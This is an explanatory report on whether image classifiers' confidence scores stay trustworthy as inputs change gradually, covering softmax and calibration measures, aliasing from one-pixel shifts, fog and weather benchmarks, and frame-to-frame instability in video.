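# Can a classifier's confidence be trusted as its input gradually changes?

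## What is a confidence score, and what would make it trustworthy as the input changes?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. An image classifier given a photograph of a road sign might return "stop sign" along with its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 such as 0.97. People act on this number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that should pass the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low.

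Researchers usually check confidence scores on collections of unrelated pictures, but many classifiers in use receive a path, which is a series of inputs that each differ only slightly from the one before. Suppose a roadside camera photographs the same stop sign every minute while fog comes in. The thickness of the fog gives each photograph a severity, which measures how far along the path it lies. While the sign is easy to read, users would want confidence to be high. As the lettering and then the outline fade and mistakes become common, confidence should fall about as fast as accuracy does. Once the fog has hidden the sign altogether, confidence should be no higher than the chance that a guess is right.

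Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured a path much like this one. They added simulated fog to 1,000 everyday photographs at eight levels, from 250 metres of visibility down to just under 2, and asked five small vision-language models (programs that answer questions about images in words) to name a marked object from four options. One of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on clear images, 74% at 15.6 metres, 38% at 7.8 metres and 25% at 3.9 metres, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence was still 0.82 at 7.8 metres and 0.81 in the thickest fog. Three other models also ended with accuracy near chance and average confidence between 0.68 and 0.84. The fifth model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, but was too low even in good visibility. Because the fog was simulated and the models were small, these figures illustrate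 the problem but don't show how common it is. By contrast, the ordinary version of a drone detector in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) made no correct detections at high confidence from about the fourth fog level onward.

Confidence that looks well behaved up to a benchmark's highest severity level may not have been tested in the conditions where the classifier fails. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificially corrupted photographs, grades the severity of its fog from 1 to 5. Fauzan and Surya converted those grades into metres of visibility and found that they cover only about 110 down to 55 metres. None of their five models lost more than 5 percentage points of accuracy in that range.

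### From logits to confidence

A neural-network classifier first computes one raw score for each category on its list. These scores are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into positive numbers that sum to one: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the total. In symbols, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

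where z_k is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, whichever class it belongs to. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. They sum to 58.3, and the confidence is 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.936.

Logits of 14, 11 and 10 would also give 0.936, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, so a road-sign classifier given a photograph of a cow assigns all of the probability to road signs, unless it has a "none of these" class.

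A related quantity, the logit margin, is the largest logit minus the second largest, which is 3 in the example. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, so the top two classes tie. Margin and confidence usually rise and fall together, but confidence can change while the margin stays the same. With a top logit of 4 and ten other classes at logit 1, the margin would still be 3, but the confidence would drop to 0.67.

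Confidence is also different from the probability of a particular class. For example, a picture might change in small steps from a duck into a rabbit, while a classifier whose only classes are duck, rabbit and cat scores each step. The logits below are invented.

| Step | Logits (duck, rabbit, cat) | Confidence | Probability of duck | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 3 |
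| 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 0 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 3 |

Duck was the predicted class at the start, so the original-class probability is the probability of duck, which only falls. Confidence falls to 0.48 and then climbs back to where it began, because from step 4 onwards it is the probability of a different class. A reversal is a fall in confidence along a path followed by a rise. This one is correct because the picture is ambiguous in the middle and clear at both ends.

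Someone who records only a classifier's confidence can miss a change in its answer. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, study a score that measures how much confidence changes when an image is slightly rotated, blurred or otherwise altered. They point out that the score stays near zero if the prediction flips to another class at the same confidence. Comparing steps 1 and 5 in the table would give a score near zero, even though the probability of duck fell from 0.94 to 0.05.

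### What should happen depends on the path

On some paths the correct category stays the same throughout, as when fog thickens in front of a stop sign or an object rotates. Confidence should then fall only to the extent that the classifier makes more mistakes, so two classifiers can justifiably have different confidence curves on the same path. In the drone study, a second version of the detector, trained for foggy conditions, still made many of its correct detections at a confidence near 0.8 at every fog severity.

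When an input gradually changes from one category to another, such as from a duck to a rabbit, we would expect confidence to dip near the semantic boundary, where people's own judgement changes, and then recover as the classifier switches to the new label.

An input can also change until it belongs to none of the classifier's categories. A handwritten digit might turn into random noise, or a familiar road sign into one that isn't on the list. No available answer is then right, and if all K classes are equally plausible, the natural confidence is 1/K, which is 0.1 for ten digits. Ordinary classifiers often give much higher scores. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an average confidence of 91% for a digit classifier given random noise.

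A single path can pass from one of these kinds to another. As fog thickens, an image keeps its category while some trace of the object is visible, but after that there is nothing to classify. Fauzan and Surya checked for this by giving the models a uniform grey picture containing only the marking box. Qwen3-VL-2B's average confidence on the grey picture was 0.82, almost the same as in the thickest fog.

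Fog is easy to add to a photograph, but turning a duck into a rabbit takes an image generator. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) blended the numerical codes for the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions and used each blend to steer the generator Stable Diffusion. They showed the resulting 300 images to people and to eight classifiers. Other researchers move through the generator's latent space, the space of codes from which it makes images.

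The gradual change takes place inside the generator. The classifier receives only the finished image, from which it computes internal activations, called its representation. Equal steps in the generator's codes do not necessarily produce equal changes in the image, let alone in the representation. If confidence changes sharply between two neighbouring images, the generator may have altered the image more than the blend suggests, or the classifier may have responded strongly to a small alteration. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring both the images and the activations, and Hu and colleagues state that their experiments do not measure the classifiers' representations.

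### Calibration, ranking and movement along a path

People who call a confidence score good can mean several things. The most familiar is calibration, agreement between confidence and accuracy: as Guo and colleagues put it, of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n answers into M groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

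ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

where B_m is the set of answers in bin m. Zero is the ideal. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the neural networks of the day were badly calibrated, mostly through overconfidence. That is no longer true across the board: *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later families of networks that were both accurate and well calibrated.

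Changing the number of bins used to compute ECE can reverse which of two classifiers looks better calibrated, as *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) discusses. A worse problem for this report is that a predictor can have zero ECE while ignoring its input. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) gives the example of a predictor that always returns the overall frequency of each class.

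Ranking right answers above wrong ones is separate from calibration. The AUROC measures this ranking. It is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier can rank well even when its confidence numbers are badly off. In the digit experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel, wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%, yet the AUROC was 0.97 because the right answers scored higher still. *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes that a correct ranking at a confidence of 0.51 contributes as much to the AUROC as one at 0.99. Changing the scores without changing their order therefore leaves the AUROC the same. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that better calibration does not guarantee better ranking. In their tests, temperature scaling, a common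 recalibration method that divides every logit by one number, reduced ECE but did little to improve the choice of which answers to accept.

Neither calibration nor ranking tests whether confidence changes in step with the input along a path. The invented classifier below passes on both but fails this test. It classifies 100 signs at each of four fog levels, and at every level it gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.3.

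| Fog | Right, of 50 answers at 0.9 | Right, of 50 answers at 0.3 | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Light | 47 | 18 | 65% | 0.60 |
| Medium | 45 | 10 | 55% | 0.60 |
| Thick | 38 | 2 | 40% | 0.60 |
| All levels | 180 of 200 (90%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60% | 0.60 |

Over all 400 answers, those with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time and those with 0.3 confidence are right 30% of the time, so the ECE is zero. The AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.81, and it is at least that high within each fog level. Yet accuracy halves between clear air and thick fog while average confidence stays the same. On average, the classifier is underconfident in clear air and light fog and overconfident in medium and thick fog, and these errors cancel out when the levels are pooled.

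Computing ECE separately at each level would reveal the problem, because it is 0.20 at both ends of this path. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) did this with real classifiers on CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images with five grades of each kind of bad weather. In the heaviest snow, a classifier trained only on clean images had an ECE above 30% and accuracy below 70%. The fog experiment shows that confidence can still rank answers well for a while as accuracy falls. Qwen3-VL-2B's AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 metres and still 0.89 at 15.6 metres, where a quarter of its answers were wrong. By 1.95 metres it had dropped to 0.53, and the score no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

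Researchers have no standard measure of movement along a path. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of language models, uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the severities with the order of the uncertainty scores. Fauzan and Surya count the steps where a signal moves the wrong way, and separately count those too large to attribute to noise. Both methods are useful for detecting a curve that changes direction, but they assess the direction of change and not its size. A signal can therefore get a perfect result even if confidence falls gradually from 0.90 to 0.85 while accuracy collapses, or if the entire drop in confidence happens in a single step.

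### Three ways to fail

A jump is a large change in confidence, or in original-class probability, over one small step of a path. If a tester halves the step and the change roughly halves too, the path was too coarse and the change was not a jump. Averages can also hide jumps. If confidence drops abruptly from 0.95 to 0.30 for each of 100 signs, but at a different thickness of fog for each, the average falls gradually. Only the separate curves show the abrupt drop that a user watching one sign would see.

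In a silent failure, accuracy falls while confidence stays high. The fog experiment contains four examples. This can also happen when the input doesn't look damaged. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers on broad categories, then tested them on unfamiliar members of the same categories. On their largest dataset, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, dropped from 91% to 61% on the unfamiliar kinds, while its average confidence dropped only from 93% to 82%. The pattern is the same as in the fog experiment, although this study compared two groups of images instead of gradually changing the input.

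The last failure is a reversal in confidence that the image's content does not support. The duck-to-rabbit table shows a legitimate reversal, so judging a rise in confidence requires checking what the picture now contains and which class now leads. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that a sharper prediction on a damaged image may reflect stronger evidence or an overconfident error. The fog data include a small, doubtful rise in confidence. Besides naming objects, the models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the marked object was a bus. Between 7.8 and 1.95 metres, InternVL3.5-2B's accuracy on these questions fell from 54% to 50%, the level expected from guessing, because the model had begun to answer "No" to almost everything. Its average confidence rose from 0.89 to 0.92 over the same range.

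## Why can confidence jump when the input barely changes?

With only two classes, softmax depends on a single number. Let m be the logit of the original class minus the logit of its rival. The original-class probability is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The logit margin is the size of m without its sign, since m turns negative once the rival has taken the lead. Suppose an input moves along a path from t = 0 to t = 1, and m falls at a constant rate:

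m = k(0.5 − t)

The two classes tie halfway along for any k. A larger k makes the logits change more for the same change in the input. The table compares a gentle slope with one ten times steeper.

| t | Original-class probability, k = 6 | Confidence, k = 6 | Original-class probability, k = 60 | Confidence, k = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
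| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

With k = 6, the original-class probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05 over the whole path, but with k = 60 the same drop happens between t = 0.45 and t = 0.55. Sampling the k = 60 path every 0.2, as in the table, never gives a confidence below 0.997, even though the label changes between the third and fourth samples.

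Confidence is below 0.95 only while m is between −2.94 and 2.94, a stretch of the path that is 5.9/k long. For k = 6 that is nearly the whole path, and for k = 60 it is about a tenth. To be sure of catching the dip, a tester needs steps shorter than this stretch, but usually doesn't know k in advance. Even if the steps miss the dip, the label or the original-class probability shows the change, as in the duck-to-rabbit example.

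The probability in this example changes continuously with the input. At k = 60, a step of 0.001 never changes it by more than 0.015. The layers of ordinary image networks are continuous too, so any jump in their confidence would become a gradual change if the steps were small enough. Whether a change counts as a jump therefore depends on what counts as a small step. For a moving object, the natural choices are one pixel and one frame of video, and the experiments below use both.

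A steep slope can come from the scale of the logits alone. Multiplying every logit by 10 would turn k = 6 into k = 60 without changing any label. Dividing the logits, as temperature scaling can do, makes confidence change more gradually, but the tie stays at t = 0.5, so the answer still changes there. Whether a small step can change the answer depends on how far the logits move compared with the margin.

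### How far must the logits move to change the label?

Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that answers this for any classifier and any kind of alteration. Suppose the original class a leads every other class by at least the margin γ. After a small change to the input, some other class b has drawn level or gone ahead. Write Δ for the list of changes in all the logits, so that Δ_a is the change in the logit of class a. Class b started at least γ behind and has closed the gap, so

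γ ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a

The length of the logit change, written ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, as in Pythagoras' theorem. For a given length, the gap closes most when a falls by exactly as much as b rises and no other logit moves. If a falls by 3 and b rises by 3, the gap closes by 6 and the length is √(9 + 9) = 4.24. In general,

γ ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

A label can change only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of the logit change. A margin of 6, which means a confidence of 0.998 with two classes, can therefore disappear only if the logits move by at least 4.24. Logits of 3 and −3 that both move to 0 reach this limit exactly, so no constant smaller than √2 would work for every classifier.

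The inequality is about distance between logits, but users care about distance between images. A Lipschitz constant connects the two. It is a number L such that the logits never move more than L times as far as the input. If an alteration changes the image by at most ε, a margin above √2 × L × ε guarantees that the label stays the same. With L = 10 and a margin of 6, no alteration smaller than 0.42 can change the label.

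Guarantees of this kind have to allow for the steepest slope anywhere in the region they cover, so they may be far too cautious for a typical image. They also depend on a measure of distance that can differ greatly from how different two images look to people. For example, if a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere. The pixel values change as much as they possibly could, but a person would hardly notice.

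Kalita and Singh avoid the Lipschitz constant by measuring typical logit changes directly. They take a set of images, which need no labels, and apply six mild alterations to each: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. For each image they record the largest logit change and multiply it by √2. With 999 images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. A new image receives a certificate if its margin exceeds the threshold. If one of the alterations changes the predicted class of a certified image, the inequality implies that the image's value was above the threshold. At most 5% of images from the same source have values that high. The bound held in all 84 runs.

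The 5% is a share of all images, including those without a certificate. If only a tenth of images had margins above the threshold, half of the certified ones could flip without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the calibration set, and Kalita and Singh caution that the threshold may be too low under distribution shift. This assumption may therefore fail for a user who needs the certificate because conditions are changing.

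### High confidence places no limit on the slope

A classifier's confidence at one input is a poor guide to its confidence at nearby inputs. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that for any margin and any slope, however large, there is a classifier with at least that margin at some input and at least that slope around it. The training loss at that input, which falls as the correct class receives more probability, can also be arbitrarily small.

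The proof constructs such a classifier with two logits. The first is A − n × s, where s is the distance moved from the starting input in one chosen direction, and the second is always 0. The margin between them starts at A and shrinks at a rate n, which can be chosen independently of A. With A = 6, the starting confidence is 0.998 whether n is 6 or 600, but the decision boundary is 1 unit away when n = 6 and only 0.01 units away when n = 600.

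The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, using one designed for the purpose, but not that trained networks have steep slopes around their confident answers. Asante and colleagues measured slopes in networks partway through training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image with random flips, crops and erased patches, then divided the change in the logits by the change in the pixels. In the last of three saved networks, the median ratio was 0.24, the 99th percentile was 0.69 and the maximum was 3.05, so sensitivity clearly varied between images. But these alterations are much larger than one small step of a path, and the ratios alone don't show whether the most sensitive images were also confident ones.

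### How moving an object by one pixel can change the answer

Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, slide small pattern detectors across the picture. When an object moves by a pixel, one would expect the detectors' responses to move by a pixel too. Many of these networks finish by adding up the responses over all positions, and the total should be the same wherever the object is. The flaw in this reasoning is the subject of Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*

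Most convolutional networks discard some positions to save computation. A layer with a stride of two keeps only every second position. Suppose a detector scans a row of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and outputs a 1 only where a dog's ear is exactly centred.

1. With the ear at position 4, the responses are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.
2. The layer keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, which hold 0, 0, 1, 0. The total is 1.
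3. The ear moves to position 5, so the 1 moves there as well.
4. The layer discards position 5. The four positions that remain hold only zeros, and the total is 0.

Suppose the logit for "dog" is 8 times this total and the logit for "cat" is always 4. The probability of "dog" is then 0.98 when the ear is on an even pixel and 0.02 when it is on an odd pixel. As the dog moves slowly across the picture, the predicted label alternates between "dog" and "cat" at every pixel, but the confidence in that label stays at 0.98.

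This effect is aliasing, which also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. Samples taken too far apart can misrepresent a signal that varies quickly. According to the sampling theorem, regular samples preserve a signal only if there are at least two for each cycle of its fastest variation. A detector with a broader response is less prone to aliasing. Suppose its responses are 1, 2 and 1 at three neighboring positions centered on the ear. Sampling the even positions gives one response of 2 when the ear is at position 4, and two responses of 1 when it is at position 5, so the total is 2 in both cases. Azulay and Weiss prove that whenever a layer's responses satisfy the sampling theorem, moving the image leaves their total unchanged.

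A deep network discards positions repeatedly. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss examined, these reductions combine to keep one position in 60 in each direction, so only about one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the output unchanged. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) traced the effect through the layers of VGG, a smaller network he trained on CIFAR-10. Up to the first layer that discards positions, the responses moved exactly with the image. After it, they did so only when the shift was a multiple of two pixels, and each later reduction doubled that multiple.

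### How often does one pixel change the label?

To find out how common such changes are, Azulay and Weiss tested six ready-made networks on 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. They compared pairs of images under four protocols:

- They cut a random square from the photograph, enlarged or reduced it to the network's input size, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
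- They shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background by blending in nearby colours.
- They left the small photograph where it was on the black background and changed its size by one pixel.

They counted how often the label changed and measured the average change in the probability of the original class. The two measures complement each other because a tiny movement can change the label when two classes are almost tied, while the probability depends on the scale of the logits. The table gives the results for the first two protocols. PyTorch and Keras are software libraries that supply their own trained versions of the same networks.

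| Network | Labels changed, moved crop | Average probability change, moved crop | Labels changed, black background | Average probability change, black background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 0.038 | 18% | 0.06 |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 0.027 | 11% | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 0.04 | 20% | 0.086 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 0.058 | 29% | 0.093 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 0.045 | 19% | 0.079 |

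The rates of label changes that people usually quote are the highest ones, close to 30%. They come from small pictures on artificial backgrounds, which look unlike the photographs in the training set. When the crop was about the size of a training image, most networks changed their label about 6% of the time.

The averages also suggest that most label changes on the black background came with smaller jumps in probability than the steep path with k = 60. For the Keras version of ResNet-50, the average probability change was 0.093 and 29% of labels changed. Even if the probability had stayed the same for every image that kept its label, the average change for the others would have been only 0.093 / 0.29 = 0.32. Azulay and Weiss show individual curves where the probability of the correct class collapses after a one-pixel shift, but those can't be typical of this protocol. For moved crops, the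 same calculation with the PyTorch version gives an upper limit of 0.66, so larger jumps may have made up more of the changes there.

Training usually includes randomly moved crops, but Azulay and Weiss found that networks learn to ignore position mainly for pictures that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject, and nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of the dog's face. Azulay and Weiss compared each test picture with its ten most similar training pictures, judging similarity by the activations of ResNet-50. The chance of a label change was near zero for pictures with close matches, but approached 30% for those without, even with ordinary crops.

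They also found that when one network was more confident about a picture, other networks tended to be more stable on it, although similarity to the training set predicted stability better. So confidence gives some information about stability in trained networks, though the theorem shows that it can't guarantee stability.

### Blurring, and why it helps only partly

Zhang uses the standard remedy from signal processing, which is to blur the responses before discarding any. Earlier designers had treated blurring as an alternative to max-pooling, a popular layer that keeps the largest response in each small window. Zhang noticed that max-pooling first takes the maximum at every position and then discards some positions, so a blur can go between the two steps.

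"Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again" gives the example of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one position, max-pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and the total doubles from 2 to 4. If the maximums are instead taken at every position and blurred before every second value is dropped, the two results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Both add up to 3.

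On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained without shifted images gave two randomly shifted copies of a picture the same label 88.1% of the time. The strongest blur raised this agreement to 98.1%. With shifted images in training, blurring raised it from 96.6% to 98.8%. On ImageNet, agreement for ResNet-50 rose by only 2.1 percentage points. Its accuracy also improved by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information.

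Azulay and Weiss then ran their own tests on Zhang's networks. Shifting a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed about 15% of labels. They trace the remaining errors to the operations that follow the blur. In their example, a blurred and thinned-out row holds 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the object and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the next, so both rows total 8. If the next layer passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. Blurring guarantees a stable total only when all later operations are linear, and the thresholds that make neural networks useful are nonlinear.

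Other designs remove the problem completely, but only under restrictive conditions. Azulay and Weiss built a small CIFAR-10 network that discards no positions. It was perfectly stable and about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, at roughly 80%, but this design takes too much computation for large pictures. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes layers that choose which positions to keep based on their responses, so the choice moves with the object. These networks are perfectly stable for circular shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side reappears on the other. Turning a real camera does not produce a circular shift, because that column disappears and new scenery enters.

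### Do large modern networks still have the problem?

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this more realistic kind of movement on much larger networks, including OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, trained on a huge collection of unlabeled pictures. They chose 1,000 ImageNet pictures whose main object stays in view in every crop, and moved the crop by one pixel.

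Their best-known result is that, for about 40% of pictures, at least one permitted shift significantly changed the network's representation. They tried every permitted shift and used the representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. The representation counted as changed if the shifted version led to a different picture than the original did. The table converts their results into the percentage of pictures that changed, for the worst shift and for a random one. AFC is a network designed to be immune to circular shifts.

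| Network | Nearest picture changed, worst shift | Nearest picture changed, random shift | Label changed, worst shift | Label changed, random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.7% | 24.0% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 43.0% | 18.0% | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | 37.6% | 15.2% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| AFC | 10.2% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 4.9% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The last column is the most relevant to someone who relies on the label, and its figures are far below 40%. The nearest picture can change easily because, when two candidates are almost equally similar, a tiny change in the representation can swap them. ResNet-50 changed its label 5.5% of the time, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found with moved crops. DINOv2 changed its label less than half as often, so newer training methods seem to have helped, but it would still change about 24 labels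 in 1,000 pictures after a random shift of one pixel. Shifman and Weiss also show a picture of a golf ball for which DINOv2's probability of the correct class rises and falls sharply as the crop moves by a few pixels.

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the picture into square patches instead of sliding detectors across it. The patches don't overlap, so moving the picture changes what falls into each one. Shifman and Weiss attribute the regular oscillations in some of DINOv2's probability curves to these changes.

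The crop selection in the last row is the proposed remedy, and it needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every 140 × 140 crop of the 224 × 224 picture, and the classifier receives only the crop with the highest score. Nearly all the crops in the original picture also exist in the shifted one, so unless the highest-scoring crop lies near the edge, the formula selects the same pixels both times and the classifier's output is identical. The formula doesn't have to find the object, since a filter of random numbers worked nearly as well as one that detects large bright or dark regions.

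For a formula whose winner is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, Shifman and Weiss prove that shifts of up to d pixels can change the output for at most a fraction

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2d) / (n − k + 1 + 2d))²

of pictures, where n is the width of the picture and k here is the width of the crop. With n = 224, k = 140 and d = 1, this is 9%. With d = 9 it is 58%, so the guarantee becomes weak for larger movements. Smaller crops would strengthen it, but they contain less of the scene. At the size they chose, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

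Crop selection makes jumps rarer but doesn't make the classifier smoother. When the formula switches to a different crop, the classifier's input changes by much more than one pixel, and its confidence can still jump. The method also covers only movement by whole pixels, so it doesn't prevent jumps when the light changes or the object turns.

### Label changes along longer sequences

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-P to measure stability over a series of small changes, rather than the single step covered by a one-pixel test. Each short sequence in ImageNet-P is made by altering one ImageNet photograph a little at a time. The ten kinds of alteration are two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, snow, brightness, sideways movement, rotation, tilting and scaling.

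The main measure is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the label changes. For m sequences of n frames each, it is

FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) × Σ_i Σ_j [f(x_ij) ≠ f(x_i,j−1)]

where x_ij is frame j of sequence i, j runs from 2 to n, f gives the label, and the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. As *NoisyMix* (2022) explains, the noise sequences need a different formula because their frames have no natural order. For these, one compares each frame with the first instead of with its neighbour. Researchers usually divide the result by the flip probability of AlexNet, an early network, and average over the ten alterations to get the mean flip rate.

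In Zhang's tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average flip probability of 7.92%, which would amount to about two label changes in 25 steps. His strongest blur reduced it to 6.90%. The mean flip rate, expressed as a percentage of AlexNet's, fell from 58.0% to 51.2%. The blur also helped with alterations other than movement, although Zhang had designed it only for movement.

The flip probability measures how often the predicted label changes, not how much the confidence changes. A network whose confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.40 in one step gets a perfect score if its top class stays the same, while one that keeps switching between two breeds of terrier at 0.49 and 0.51 gets a poor score. The measure is useful only alongside accuracy, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label also scores perfectly.

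### Neighbouring frames of video

ImageNet-P's alterations are artificial, but real video contains changes that no simple formula reproduces, such as an animal shifting its posture. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues built two test sets from existing video collections. They picked one frame from each video and took up to ten frames before it and ten after, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four expert annotators then compared each neighbouring frame with the chosen one and removed those that showed significant movement, blur or a change of background. This left 3,139 groups of nearly identical frames, with 57,897 frames in total.

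The researchers first measured accuracy on the chosen frames, then counted a group of frames as correct only if the classifier was right on every frame in it. Under the stricter measure, median accuracy across more than 45 models fell by 16 percentage points on the first test set and 10 on the second.

| Network | Test set | Accuracy on chosen frame | Accuracy on worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5% | 52.5% |
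| ResNet-50, with extra training on video frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 80.8% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-152, with extra training on video frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | YTBB-Robust | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-152, with extra training on video frames | YTBB-Robust | 92.9% | 84.7% |

Extra training on video frames improved accuracy a good deal, but on the first test set it left the gap between the chosen and worst frames almost unchanged. Training with added noise, blur or compression errors didn't help much either. Real changes in the scene explain only a small part of the gap for ResNet-152. Removing the frames that human reviewers identified as having such changes reduced its gap on the first test set from 16.2 to 14.4 points.

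Counting the worst of about 20 frames makes the gap look larger than the risk in any one frame. For the first network in the table, about 22% of the groups whose chosen frame was classified correctly had an error in another frame. If errors occurred independently, an error rate of 1.2% per frame would produce that figure. Real errors cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why an earlier measurement found a much smaller effect. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), which did not use the worst frame or have people review the pairs, found that the best classifiers lost about 3% accuracy over the same 0.3 seconds. The larger figure is the relevant one for a system that acts on a single frame, such as an alarm that sounds at the first detection. A system that combines its answers over several frames can tolerate an isolated error.

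Shankar and colleagues report accuracy, so their totals don't show how far confidence moved. However, they include three pairs of frames that look almost identical, and a ResNet-152's confidence differs substantially within each pair.

More recent work tries to remove these jumps through training. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Time in Static Classifiers*, create artificial sequences from single photographs by gradually changing the rotation, brightness, position and other properties. During training, they penalise abrupt changes in the predicted probabilities from one image to the next. They train only a small classifier on top of a large, fixed network. The classifier can learn to give less weight to features that jump between neighbouring images, but the jumps inside the large network remain. All the images in a sequence also belong to the same class, so the correct answer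 never changes. If the class did change partway through a sequence, a classifier that had been strongly penalised for abrupt changes might switch too late.

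## Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy when conditions get steadily worse?

A classifier's confidence can change smoothly and still mislead, because it may fall more slowly than accuracy, as it did in the fog experiment. To measure the gap, researchers need to make conditions worse in a controlled way while keeping the correct answer the same.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test classifiers on steadily worse images. They damaged ImageNet photographs in 15 standard ways, plus a few extras, each at five strengths numbered 1 to 5. The standard types are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital damage (lower contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C were made the same way from smaller photographs. Because the damaged and clean versions show the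 same scene, any difference in accuracy or confidence comes from the damage.

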